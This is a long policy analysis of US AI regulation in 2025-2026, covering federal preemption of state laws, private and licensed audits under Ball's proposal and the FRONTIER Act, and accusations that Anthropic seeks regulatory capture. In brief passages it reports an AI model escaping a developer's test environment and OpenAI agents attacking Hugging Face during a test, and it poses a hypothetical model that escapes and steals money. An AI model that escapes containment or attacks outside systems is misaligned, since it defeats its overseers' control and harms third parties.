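The smaller one, $39 billion, would come from cheaper contractors. Washington spends about $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services such as consulting and accounting. Wagener takes a survey finding that AI makes the workers who use it 15 percent more productive, assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent, and multiplies the two to get a saving of 3 percent. That calculation is right only if 20 more workers in every 100 start using AI. If 40 in 100 already use it and their number grows by a fifth, only 8 more start, and the saving falls to 1.2 percent, or about $16 billion. Contractors would also have to pass the whole saving on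 to the government.

The larger part, $561 billion, is extra tax revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated that AI would make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035. That is about $659 billion in that year, of which the Treasury would collect 17.3 percent, or $114 billion. Wagener makes the same calculation for each year from 2026 and adds up the results.

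Penn Wharton estimated what AI would add to the economy, but Wagener credits all of it to preemption. His comparison assumes that AI would add nothing to GDP before 2036 if states kept their laws. He argues that state rules would slow adoption by delaying products, shrinking markets and raising insurance costs, but he never estimates by how much. If the rules prevented 5 percent of AI's contribution, his method would give $28 billion instead of $561 billion. He also subtracts nothing for the harm that state laws might prevent.

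Six months earlier, Wagener's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), also for CCIA, had put the benefit at up to $269 billion. That paper used a higher figure for AI's effect on workers and a lower one for its effect on the economy, but it too attributed the whole gain in growth to preemption. The total more than doubled because Wagener changed his forecast of AI's benefits, and he still had no measure of what state laws cost. A better study would compare adoption by similar businesses in states with and without such laws. Until someone does that, the patchwork argument is plausible but lacks a reliable estimate of the cost.

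### The case for letting states act

Defenders of state laws point out that Congress hasn't written any of its own. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* accuses Thierer and a co-author of offering a false choice between a coherent national law and a patchwork of state laws. It argues that the choice in practice is between a patchwork and almost no lasting law. This is a good reply to anyone who wants preemption first and federal rules later, but it has less force against a bill that would do both at once.

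The essay goes too far when it says that the costs of regulation are trivial for trillion-dollar companies. That is probably true of SB 53, but Colorado's act covered many far smaller firms.

Some of the states' defenders are conservatives. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same panel as Schruers that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He wants them to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and he criticised a proposal to block certain state laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. So even a strong federalist would let the federal government handle the risks that the safety movement's own state laws address, if it were willing to act. In the meantime, Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would make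 AI companies publish safety protocols and report incidents.

Colorado offers some support for the idea of states as laboratories. The state passed a broad law, its own officials found problems with it, other states declined to copy it, and the legislature replaced it before it took effect. Companies still had to prepare for rules that kept changing, and federal pressure may have hastened the result. But if Congress had passed the same law for the whole country in 2024, the mistake would have been larger and probably harder to reverse.

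### Attempts at preemption

The first serious attempt to block state AI regulation was a moratorium in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republicans' tax and spending bill of 2025. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and local governments for ten years from regulating AI models and systems. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote a clear rejection but sees the episode as a sign of lasting pressure to centralise power over new technology.

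The moratorium's breadth helps explain its defeat. It covered more than frontier models and threatened rules on chatbots and automated decisions as well as safety laws, so even senators who didn't care about SB 53 had reasons to oppose it. Safety groups also campaigned against the moratorium, so they are partly responsible for the survival of other states' laws. But they were one part of a very large coalition, and the moratorium, which lost 99 to 1, would very likely have failed without them.

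In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, and Trump backed the idea on social media, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025). CCIA published its $600 billion estimate during that campaign. When Congress again failed to pass preemption, Trump turned to executive action.

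Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of a federal broadband programme's funding not needed to build networks. The order could not repeal any state law, because a president has no authority to do so, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, pointed out. Hochul still signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, though Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the act might face a federal challenge.

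In January 2026 a coalition letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), made a more modest proposal to Congress. It would displace only certain laws specific to AI, and only for a limited period while Congress worked on a lasting framework. On 20 March the White House published a legislative framework that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Like the letter, the framework had no legal force. EPIC objected that it offered little protection and much promotion, while Schruers welcomed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

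On 1 July 2026, a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about state AI laws. Under that statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Implied preemption means that a state law gives way because it conflicts with federal law, even though Congress never explicitly said so. But a court would decide whether a conflict existed, and the commission would have to identify the federal rules that the state law contradicted, which is difficult because Congress has passed so few rules on AI. Colorado had also replaced the act used as the example by July.

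These measures had mixed effects on the states. Colorado weakened its law while facing a lawsuit, though its governor and legislators had wanted changes long before then. Connecticut still passed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026, and Governor Ned Lamont signed it even though CCIA had asked him to veto it. By the end of November, no court had ruled on the legal theories behind the executive order or the FTC's proposal.

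Democrats will control the House from January, and Trahan is rewriting the preemption clause of the FRONTIER Act so that stricter state laws would survive. At the panel in early December, Fiefia doubted that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler didn't expect one either. Schruers expected some federal movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

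## Independent audits in place of licences, and the FRONTIER Act

Some critics of licensing still want an outside check on frontier developers. Dean Ball proposes that private auditors do most of the work of a licensing agency, with the government supervising them. A version of this idea reached Congress in 2026 as the FRONTIER Act. Encode (formerly Encode Justice), which had sponsored SB 1047, praised the bill, as did the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball has worked.

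### Audits in exchange for legal protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that a legislature create a commission to license private oversight bodies. The commission judges each applicant on its technical ability and its independence from the AI industry. Each licensed body then writes its own safety and security standards. A developer may seek a certificate from a body of its choice, which audits the developer once a year.

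In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. If a customer misuses a certified model to hurt someone, the victim can't sue the developer. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws the certificate because the developer broke the body's standards. The commission reviews the bodies periodically and can revoke the licence of any that neglects its work.

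Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to steal $40 million from a hospital. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the model instead escaped from the developer's own test and stole the money, the safe harbour would not apply. Ball gives almost this example, and a year later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Ball argues that the law already treats other basic technologies this way, since fraud victims can't sue the phone company whose lines the fraudster used. He also thinks tort law leads people to sue the wrong companies. A Chinese start-up built an AI agent called Manus on models from Anthropic and Alibaba, and Ball expects that anyone Manus injured would sue Anthropic because it is the easiest company to reach, even if it had little to do with the harm. He notes that only about half the money awarded in tort cases goes to victims, compared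 with an estimated 85 percent under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

Unlike the vaccine scheme, Ball's outline has no public fund to pay victims, so the hospital would recover only what the criminal still had. The phone comparison is also imperfect, because a phone line doesn't give the caller expert help with a crime. Ball acknowledges that phone and power companies are among the most heavily regulated businesses in America. The value of his safe harbour therefore depends on the quality of the audits that replace the lawsuits.

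Ball wants the commission to license several bodies so that they compete on cost and method. One might specialise in open models and another in start-ups that sell AI agents. The idea draws heavily on a paper about "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Ball discloses that Clark co-founded Anthropic, which the plan would cover.

### Lenient auditors and reluctant developers

If developers choose their auditors, they may choose the most lenient one. Under Ball's proposal, if a model causes a disaster after a careless audit, the commission can revoke the auditor's licence. Every developer certified by that auditor then loses its legal protection, so developers have a reason to avoid auditors known to be lax.

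Ball calls this a blunt instrument. The penalty also comes only after something has gone badly wrong, and officials may hesitate to shut down a body if it certifies most of the industry. Financial auditing has had the same problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen left four large firms to audit most big companies.

Auditors also need expertise found mostly inside the companies they audit, and staff who come from those companies may still own shares in them. Ball suggests making these staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the auditors' boards, or limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background.

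A more serious weakness is that a careless developer doesn't have to join. Ball regards voluntary membership as a strength because private governance would have to compete with ordinary tort law. A company that stayed out would still face lawsuits, and its business customers might prefer a certified rival. That should persuade a rich, cautious company to join, but a start-up with few assets to lose has less reason to.

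Ball offers softer versions of the safe harbour. Full protection could apply only to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or the protection could end altogether. Ending it above the threshold is the better choice if the aim is to prevent catastrophes.

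### State bills and a simpler kind of audit

California legislators took up parts of the idea in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. The original version would have let developers use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would require anyone conducting an AI audit required by state law to enrol with a state agency first, and would let the public report misconduct by auditors.

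Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a safety bill for frontier models, shortly before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill puts duties on frontier developers, as SB 53 and the RAISE Act do. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors later named all three as laws their bill was meant to displace.

That June, Ball also proposed a simpler arrangement: certified auditors would check whether each laboratory followed its own safety framework, much as an accountant checks whether a company followed its stated procedures. This avoids arguments about which procedure is safest, but as with SB 53, a company can pass by promising very little. Under his 2025 plan, the private body set the standard instead of the developer.

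### From the June draft to the July bill

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on vetting models. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which kept the parts of the draft that concern the Commerce Department.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have required developers with more than $500 million of revenue to publish safety frameworks and hire auditors licensed by CAISI, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that audits would take place twice a year. These developers would also have had to report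 accidents to CAISI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have given CAISI a permanent basis in law. The draft also had a section protecting whistleblowers.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), changed most of this:

| | June discussion draft | July bill, H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heavier duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million of revenue | "Large" developers, with at least $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years |
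| Who needs a licensed auditor | The same companies | "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over three years |
| Who licenses the auditors | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State law | No state rules on AI development for three years | No new state duties on developers in three areas, with no end date |

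The bill doesn't mention CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would write the rules, receive accident reports and license the auditors.

The bill covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It then sorts them by spending, much as Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan had recommended, but adds revenue tests that they had left out. As under SB 53, a laboratory that sold nothing would not face the heavier duties.

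The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but never lower them. That should reassure critics who feared that an agency would keep expanding its own reach, which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have made easy. But if better algorithms allowed developers to train dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### What the auditors would check

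The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new model, and to report serious incidents, including losing control of a model, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to alert law enforcement within 24 hours. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited an escape from a developer's test environment that same week as the kind of incident that shouldn't stay secret.

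Large developers would also publish a safety framework and follow it. The government would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, so a company could not satisfy the law with empty promises. An outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had complied with its framework. The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee could not depend on the result. Large developers would also have to register with the Commerce Department every year. The bill gives officials no power to refuse a company that files the form and pays the registration fee, so registration is not a licence.

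Very large developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough and to report at least every six months. Safeguards would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion of benefits and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so the model passes. If the chance were 1 in 10, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. The standard is sensible in principle, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well, as Carpenter and Ezell warned about AI approval in general.

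The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will carry out any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has a week to say whether the plan is enough. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report. It faces fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or misleading the government, but the bill lists no fine for failing to make a recommended correction. The verifier can't stop a release, though its findings can embarrass the company. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

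The bill has several defences against lenient verifiers. Officials would have to approve a verifier's methods before licensing it, and could order another assessment to check its findings. They would have to revoke its licence if the models it had approved turned out not to be adequately safe, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But if a verifier lost its licence, its other clients would lose only their auditor, so the bill lacks the shared penalty that Ball thought would keep developers honest.

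### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

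No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This partly meets Ball's and Londoño's demand for rules that bind the government. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it gave almost no explanation. Under the bill, the department would have had to describe the danger and any correction that would remove it.

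The protection has gaps, though. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. Anthropic's restrictions lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could end before a judge considered it. An official could also avoid the procedure by citing a reason other than an imminent catastrophe, such as an ordinary export-control concern.

### How much the two sides agree

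The July bill drew support from some unlikely allies. *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quotes Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who called the bill "light-touch" and liked that verifiers could adapt faster than fixed rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced anywhere, though he still wanted changes. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought it much better than the June draft but said important issues remained. Andrew Freedman praised the competitive market in verifiers. He runs Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his 2025 paper.

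Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they overstate the bill's support. But they show that a right-of-centre think tank and a sponsor of SB 1047 can accept compulsory audits of the largest developers. Neither a16z nor CCIA was among the nine organisations quoted.

Free-market arguments against licensing apply only partly to these audits. Daniel Lyons of AEI warned that official approval creates a false sense of security, and a verifier's favourable opinion could do the same. Cost is a weaker objection. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the bill by saying it would affect only a handful of companies and spare start-ups. Anthropic reportedly pays Accenture $200 million a year for evaluation. Even at that price, a company that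 barely qualified as very large would spend 6 percent of its AI budget on verification, and most start-ups would pay nothing.

The bill still differs from Ball's 2025 plan in making audits compulsory. For catastrophic risks, compulsory audits are better, because the company most likely to cause a disaster may be the one that would refuse an audit. The drawback is that the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for every assessment, which might leave the verifiers competing on little except price. Ball wanted a commission with narrow powers and several bodies trying different methods.

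Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from lawsuits. The bill instead leaves developers exposed to ordinary state tort law and gives licensed verifiers immunity from claims over a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Some protection for verifiers makes sense, because few firms would agree to audit a frontier developer if one mistake could bring a trillion-dollar claim. But with immunity this broad, the main penalty for careless work is the threat of losing a licence. There is little reason to add Ball's safe harbour for developers, since it was meant to persuade them to volunteer.

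### Whether states may go further

The June draft's three-year freeze on state laws caused most of the early opposition. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety advocacy group, objected that the freeze turned a floor into a ceiling. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

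In July the sponsors narrowed the freeze but removed its end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risks. They could still enforce general laws, protect children, and regulate the people and businesses that use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets, so the word "new" apparently does not spare existing laws.

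The July bill would also have left a gap between state and federal rules. If it had become law on 1 January 2027, states would have had to stop enforcing those duties at once, while large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish a federal safety framework. Very large developers would have had to hire a verifier within a year of the government licensing the first one available. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements were ready. That change would be easy to make, and there is no good safety argument against it.

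On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan released an outline that replaced this clause with floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. In July she had praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

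A floor requires someone to decide which law is more protective. Utah's HB 286, a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that failed in 2026, shows why this is difficult. It would have given companies 15 days to report an incident, which is weaker than the July bill's 72 hours, but it would have let whistleblowers sue, which the July bill did not. A court comparing the laws clause by clause could keep the stronger part of each, while a court comparing them as a whole might keep or strike down the entire state law. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear which approach she intended.

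According to Keith, Matt Schruers of CCIA told a panel on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". A federal floor doesn't guarantee one, because any state could still add stricter duties. Alan Butler of EPIC answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections, which would leave states less reason to go further. This would satisfy both men if Congress could agree on strong enough rules, but the White House had already called Fiefia's much milder bill "unfixable".

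The House referred the July bill to two committees on the day Trahan introduced it, and neither is known to have voted on it. Unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January, she will have to introduce it again. Even if every Democrat supported her version, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

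## The charge that Anthropic wants rules that shut out rivals

Anthropic has asked Congress to make companies like itself hire outside evaluators. Critics on the tech right suspect a commercial purpose, since a rich company can absorb the cost of regulation more easily than a poorer rival. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, and by December it had sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The opinion piece accuses Amodei of seeking rules that his own associates would administer.

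### Sacks, Clark and Baker

Sacks suspected early on that Anthropic had an agenda. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2025, he called widespread job losses and loss of control over AI "legitimate things to worry about", but said Anthropic hyped them beyond what the evidence supported. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks.

The quarrel became public that October, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared people to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find "true creatures" that they have made but don't fully understand.

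Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The speech gives this charge little support. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor their products for harm to mental health and publish what they know about misaligned systems. He didn't ask for licences. He was arguing for transparency rules before a crisis came, though a suspicious reader might point to his remark that a crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he hoped to avoid the kind of reactive, restrictive regulation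 he thought nuclear power had faced.

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the same podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn, Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself hadn't denied it. But Baker named no witness, so Baker's account is poor evidence of what Anthropic wants.

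Amodei answered the broader charge by writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller competitors. In his view, AI concentrates economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* adds that he thought stricter tests for frontier models could help challengers, including developers of open models. Sacks replied that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he himself considered it "too powerful to centralize".

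Evidence can settle some of this dispute. Legislative records show how involved Anthropic was in the state laws, and the text of each proposal shows whose costs it would raise. It is much harder to establish whether Anthropic believes its own warnings.

### Anthropic's record on legislation

Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. Several weeks later, on 21 August 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it wasn't certain. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* says the company opposed SB 1047, which the letter contradicts.

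Anthropic was clearer about SB 53. In October 2025, a week after Sacks's accusation, Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the company had supported the bill because it couldn't wait for Congress. He had also argued in the New York Times that the proposed ten-year moratorium on state laws was "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. Anthropic also backed other bills, including the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder.

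| Measure | Anthropic's position | Its known influence on the text |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | "Support if Amended", then a cautious judgment in favour | Asked for the amendment that tied the largest penalties to actual or imminent harm |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Congress (2025) | Opposed | None known |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Supported before it passed | Says it proposed an early version of the exemption for companies with less than $500 million of revenue |
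| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Supported | None known |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Supported | Some amendments on audits answered its concerns |
| FRONTIER Act, Congress (2026) | No known endorsement | None known, but it circulated a competing draft |

This record doesn't support Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a frenzy. When he made it, SB 53 was the only state law on catastrophic AI risk, and three advocacy groups had sponsored it. Anthropic also opposed the moratorium, but so did nearly the whole Senate.

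Anthropic did influence several of the frontier bills, and it usually asked for narrower or lighter duties. In Illinois, according to the radio station Rewind 93.5, legislators clarified who could act as an auditor, what an audit should include and how auditors would protect trade secrets. They were responding to Anthropic, but also to Senate Republicans, a safety group and a state agency.

SB 315 is better evidence of industry influence than SB 53. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* that Illinois lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". But OpenAI also backed the bill and wanted other states to copy it, according to *Illinois passes landmark AI safety law, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic*, an automated news summary from PulseAugur. Companies that persuade states to pass matching laws also reduce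 the patchwork that critics of state regulation complain about.

### Who bears the costs

Suppose a safety law costs every covered company $2 million a year for staff, reports and legal advice, whatever its size. Outside evaluation could cost far more. Anthropic pays Accenture about $200 million a year for it, by The American Conservative's figures. As a share of revenue, these costs would be:

| Company's yearly revenue | $2 million a year | $200 million a year |
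|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| $500 million, just above the threshold | 0.4% | 40% |
| Below the threshold, and so exempt | Nothing | Nothing |

The smaller covered company bears a burden 100 times as heavy for its size, so the critics are right that fixed costs favour the largest companies. But the burden is still small. At $2 million a year, it is about 3 percent of the $70 million that a training run at the usual American threshold cost in 2024. The exempt company pays nothing, which gives it a slight advantage over both covered companies.

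A threshold also penalises growth. A company whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million would pay $2 million to earn another $20 million, which is like a 10 percent tax on the increase. This matters less if the company is growing very fast. In 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. At that pace, a company would double its revenue, and halve the cost as a share of revenue, in a little over three months.

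The Accenture contract is a more serious worry, because no company with $500 million of revenue could afford anything similar. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation, and the FRONTIER Act would apply its safeguard reviews only to companies that spend at least $10 billion on AI. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risks from many companies below that threshold. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

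On this duty, Anthropic's proposal would burden medium-sized rivals more than the bill in Congress would. A smaller developer would presumably need a much cheaper assessment than Anthropic's, and the framework suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. Whether the duty shuts anyone out depends on how much evaluation the regulator demands. The exemption could also shrink, because the framework has an agency review the coverage criteria every year and says that a threshold based on capability may eventually make sense. Under such a threshold, small companies that build dangerous models would lose their exemption, which is reasonable for safety but makes Amodei's promise to them less secure.

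Amodei's reply about start-ups addresses only part of the charge. He said that harming them would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. That is true of start-ups that build products with Claude, but the critics also worry about companies that want to train a competing model.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that audits cost a large company little, whereas liability grows with the harm a product can do, so a company that wanted to protect itself would ask for audits and keep quiet about liability. Amodei did not mention product liability in his September essay. But Anthropic had already said in its June framework that complying with federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption in its favour. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in his second essay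 Amodei again wanted companies to pay for damage they cause through carelessness, whether or not they have followed the AI rules. Anthropic therefore accepts more developer liability than Dean Ball, who proposed a safe harbour for certified developers, or a16z's Anjney Midha, who wanted no liability for models at all.

The second essay also proposes a delay of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successor. If the law compared each model with the best in the industry, mainly the leaders would have to wait, and their rivals would gain up to three months. If it compared each model with the same company's previous one, rivals would have to wait too, and the leaders could keep their advantage. Whether Amodei's proposals would slow the frontier and help challengers, as he claims, depends on details like this one.

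### Open models and copying

Developers of open models have the most reason to worry. Quartz (2026) reports that Amodei wants compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. But the framework would have an agency consider how risky a model is "as deployed", with its safeguards active. A closed model might therefore pass while an open model with the same abilities failed, because users can strip the open model's safeguards.

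Townhall argues that Meta has the most to lose. Townhall says the best open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, and it thinks competition will close that gap unless Washington intervenes. Meta, which made more than $60 billion in profit in 2025, could easily afford the tests but would have difficulty passing them.

A rule like this would help Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. It also has a sound safety reason, because nobody can withdraw an open model after release if it turns out to help people make a pathogen. A company could therefore support the same wording out of fear of pathogens or of competitors. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open models while addressing their particular risks, but he has not explained how a very capable open model could meet such a rule.

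Anthropic's position on distillation, the copying of a model's abilities through its outputs, is better evidence for the charge than anything in SB 53. Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation of American models, and Anthropic told the Senate that Alibaba had carried out the largest known distillation attack against it. He also wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China. He says both policies are meant to stop China from building more powerful AI, but they would also directly obstruct companies trying to catch up with Anthropic. The tech right usually complains about Anthropic's support for safety rules, which obstruct rivals much less directly.

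### The bill that Anthropic did draft

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing its own bill to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, who would have to register with the department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

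The draft bill angered safety advocates. Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* accused Anthropic of putting its business before safety. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the bill would take away state courts' power to halt dangerous models and make it extremely hard for the federal government to halt them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable", but thought its rulemaking and emergency powers were much weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. He was also surprised that the government wouldn't license the evaluators, who might compete to be the cheapest and least demanding.

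Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state laws only if it passed federal rules at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. The draft didn't meet that condition. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reprints a reply from Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, who said that some members of Congress won't support a safety law unless it also limits regulation. He promised to revise the clause, and six weeks later Amodei said that federal law should generally be a minimum that states could exceed.

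The draft does look self-interested, but not in the way Sacks described. It would protect every frontier developer, including Anthropic's closest rivals, from regulators, and it wouldn't keep start-ups out. Some of it has an innocent explanation. The government had shut down Anthropic's best models in June, giving almost no reason, and Bullock accepted that someone who cared about safety might still want to limit the powers of a president who disliked a particular company. That doesn't explain why Anthropic left the evaluators unlicensed.

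### What other companies wanted

In 2024 Google and Meta wrote to Senator Wiener with concerns about SB 1047, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI wanted federal regulation instead, according to Jahnavi Nidumolu of Reuters. These companies could have paid for compliance more easily than Anthropic, which was much smaller then. If the bill had been a good way for large companies to shut out small ones, all three should have welcomed it. Meta's open models might explain its opposition, but that explanation works less well for Google and OpenAI.

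Anthropic was the only major developer to back SB 53 publicly before it passed. OpenAI then said it could "live with it", and Meta called it a step in the right direction, although CCIA, which lobbies for Meta and Google, had opposed the bill. OpenAI later moved much closer to Anthropic's position. According to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, published by the hostile newsletter Malone News, OpenAI called for compulsory national safety rules in September 2026 and endorsed four pending California bills. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI oversight body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers, and Amodei supported the idea. By late 2026, critics could no longer treat support for regulation as a strategy unique to Anthropic, though they could more plausibly suspect the leading companies as a group of wanting to shut out rivals.

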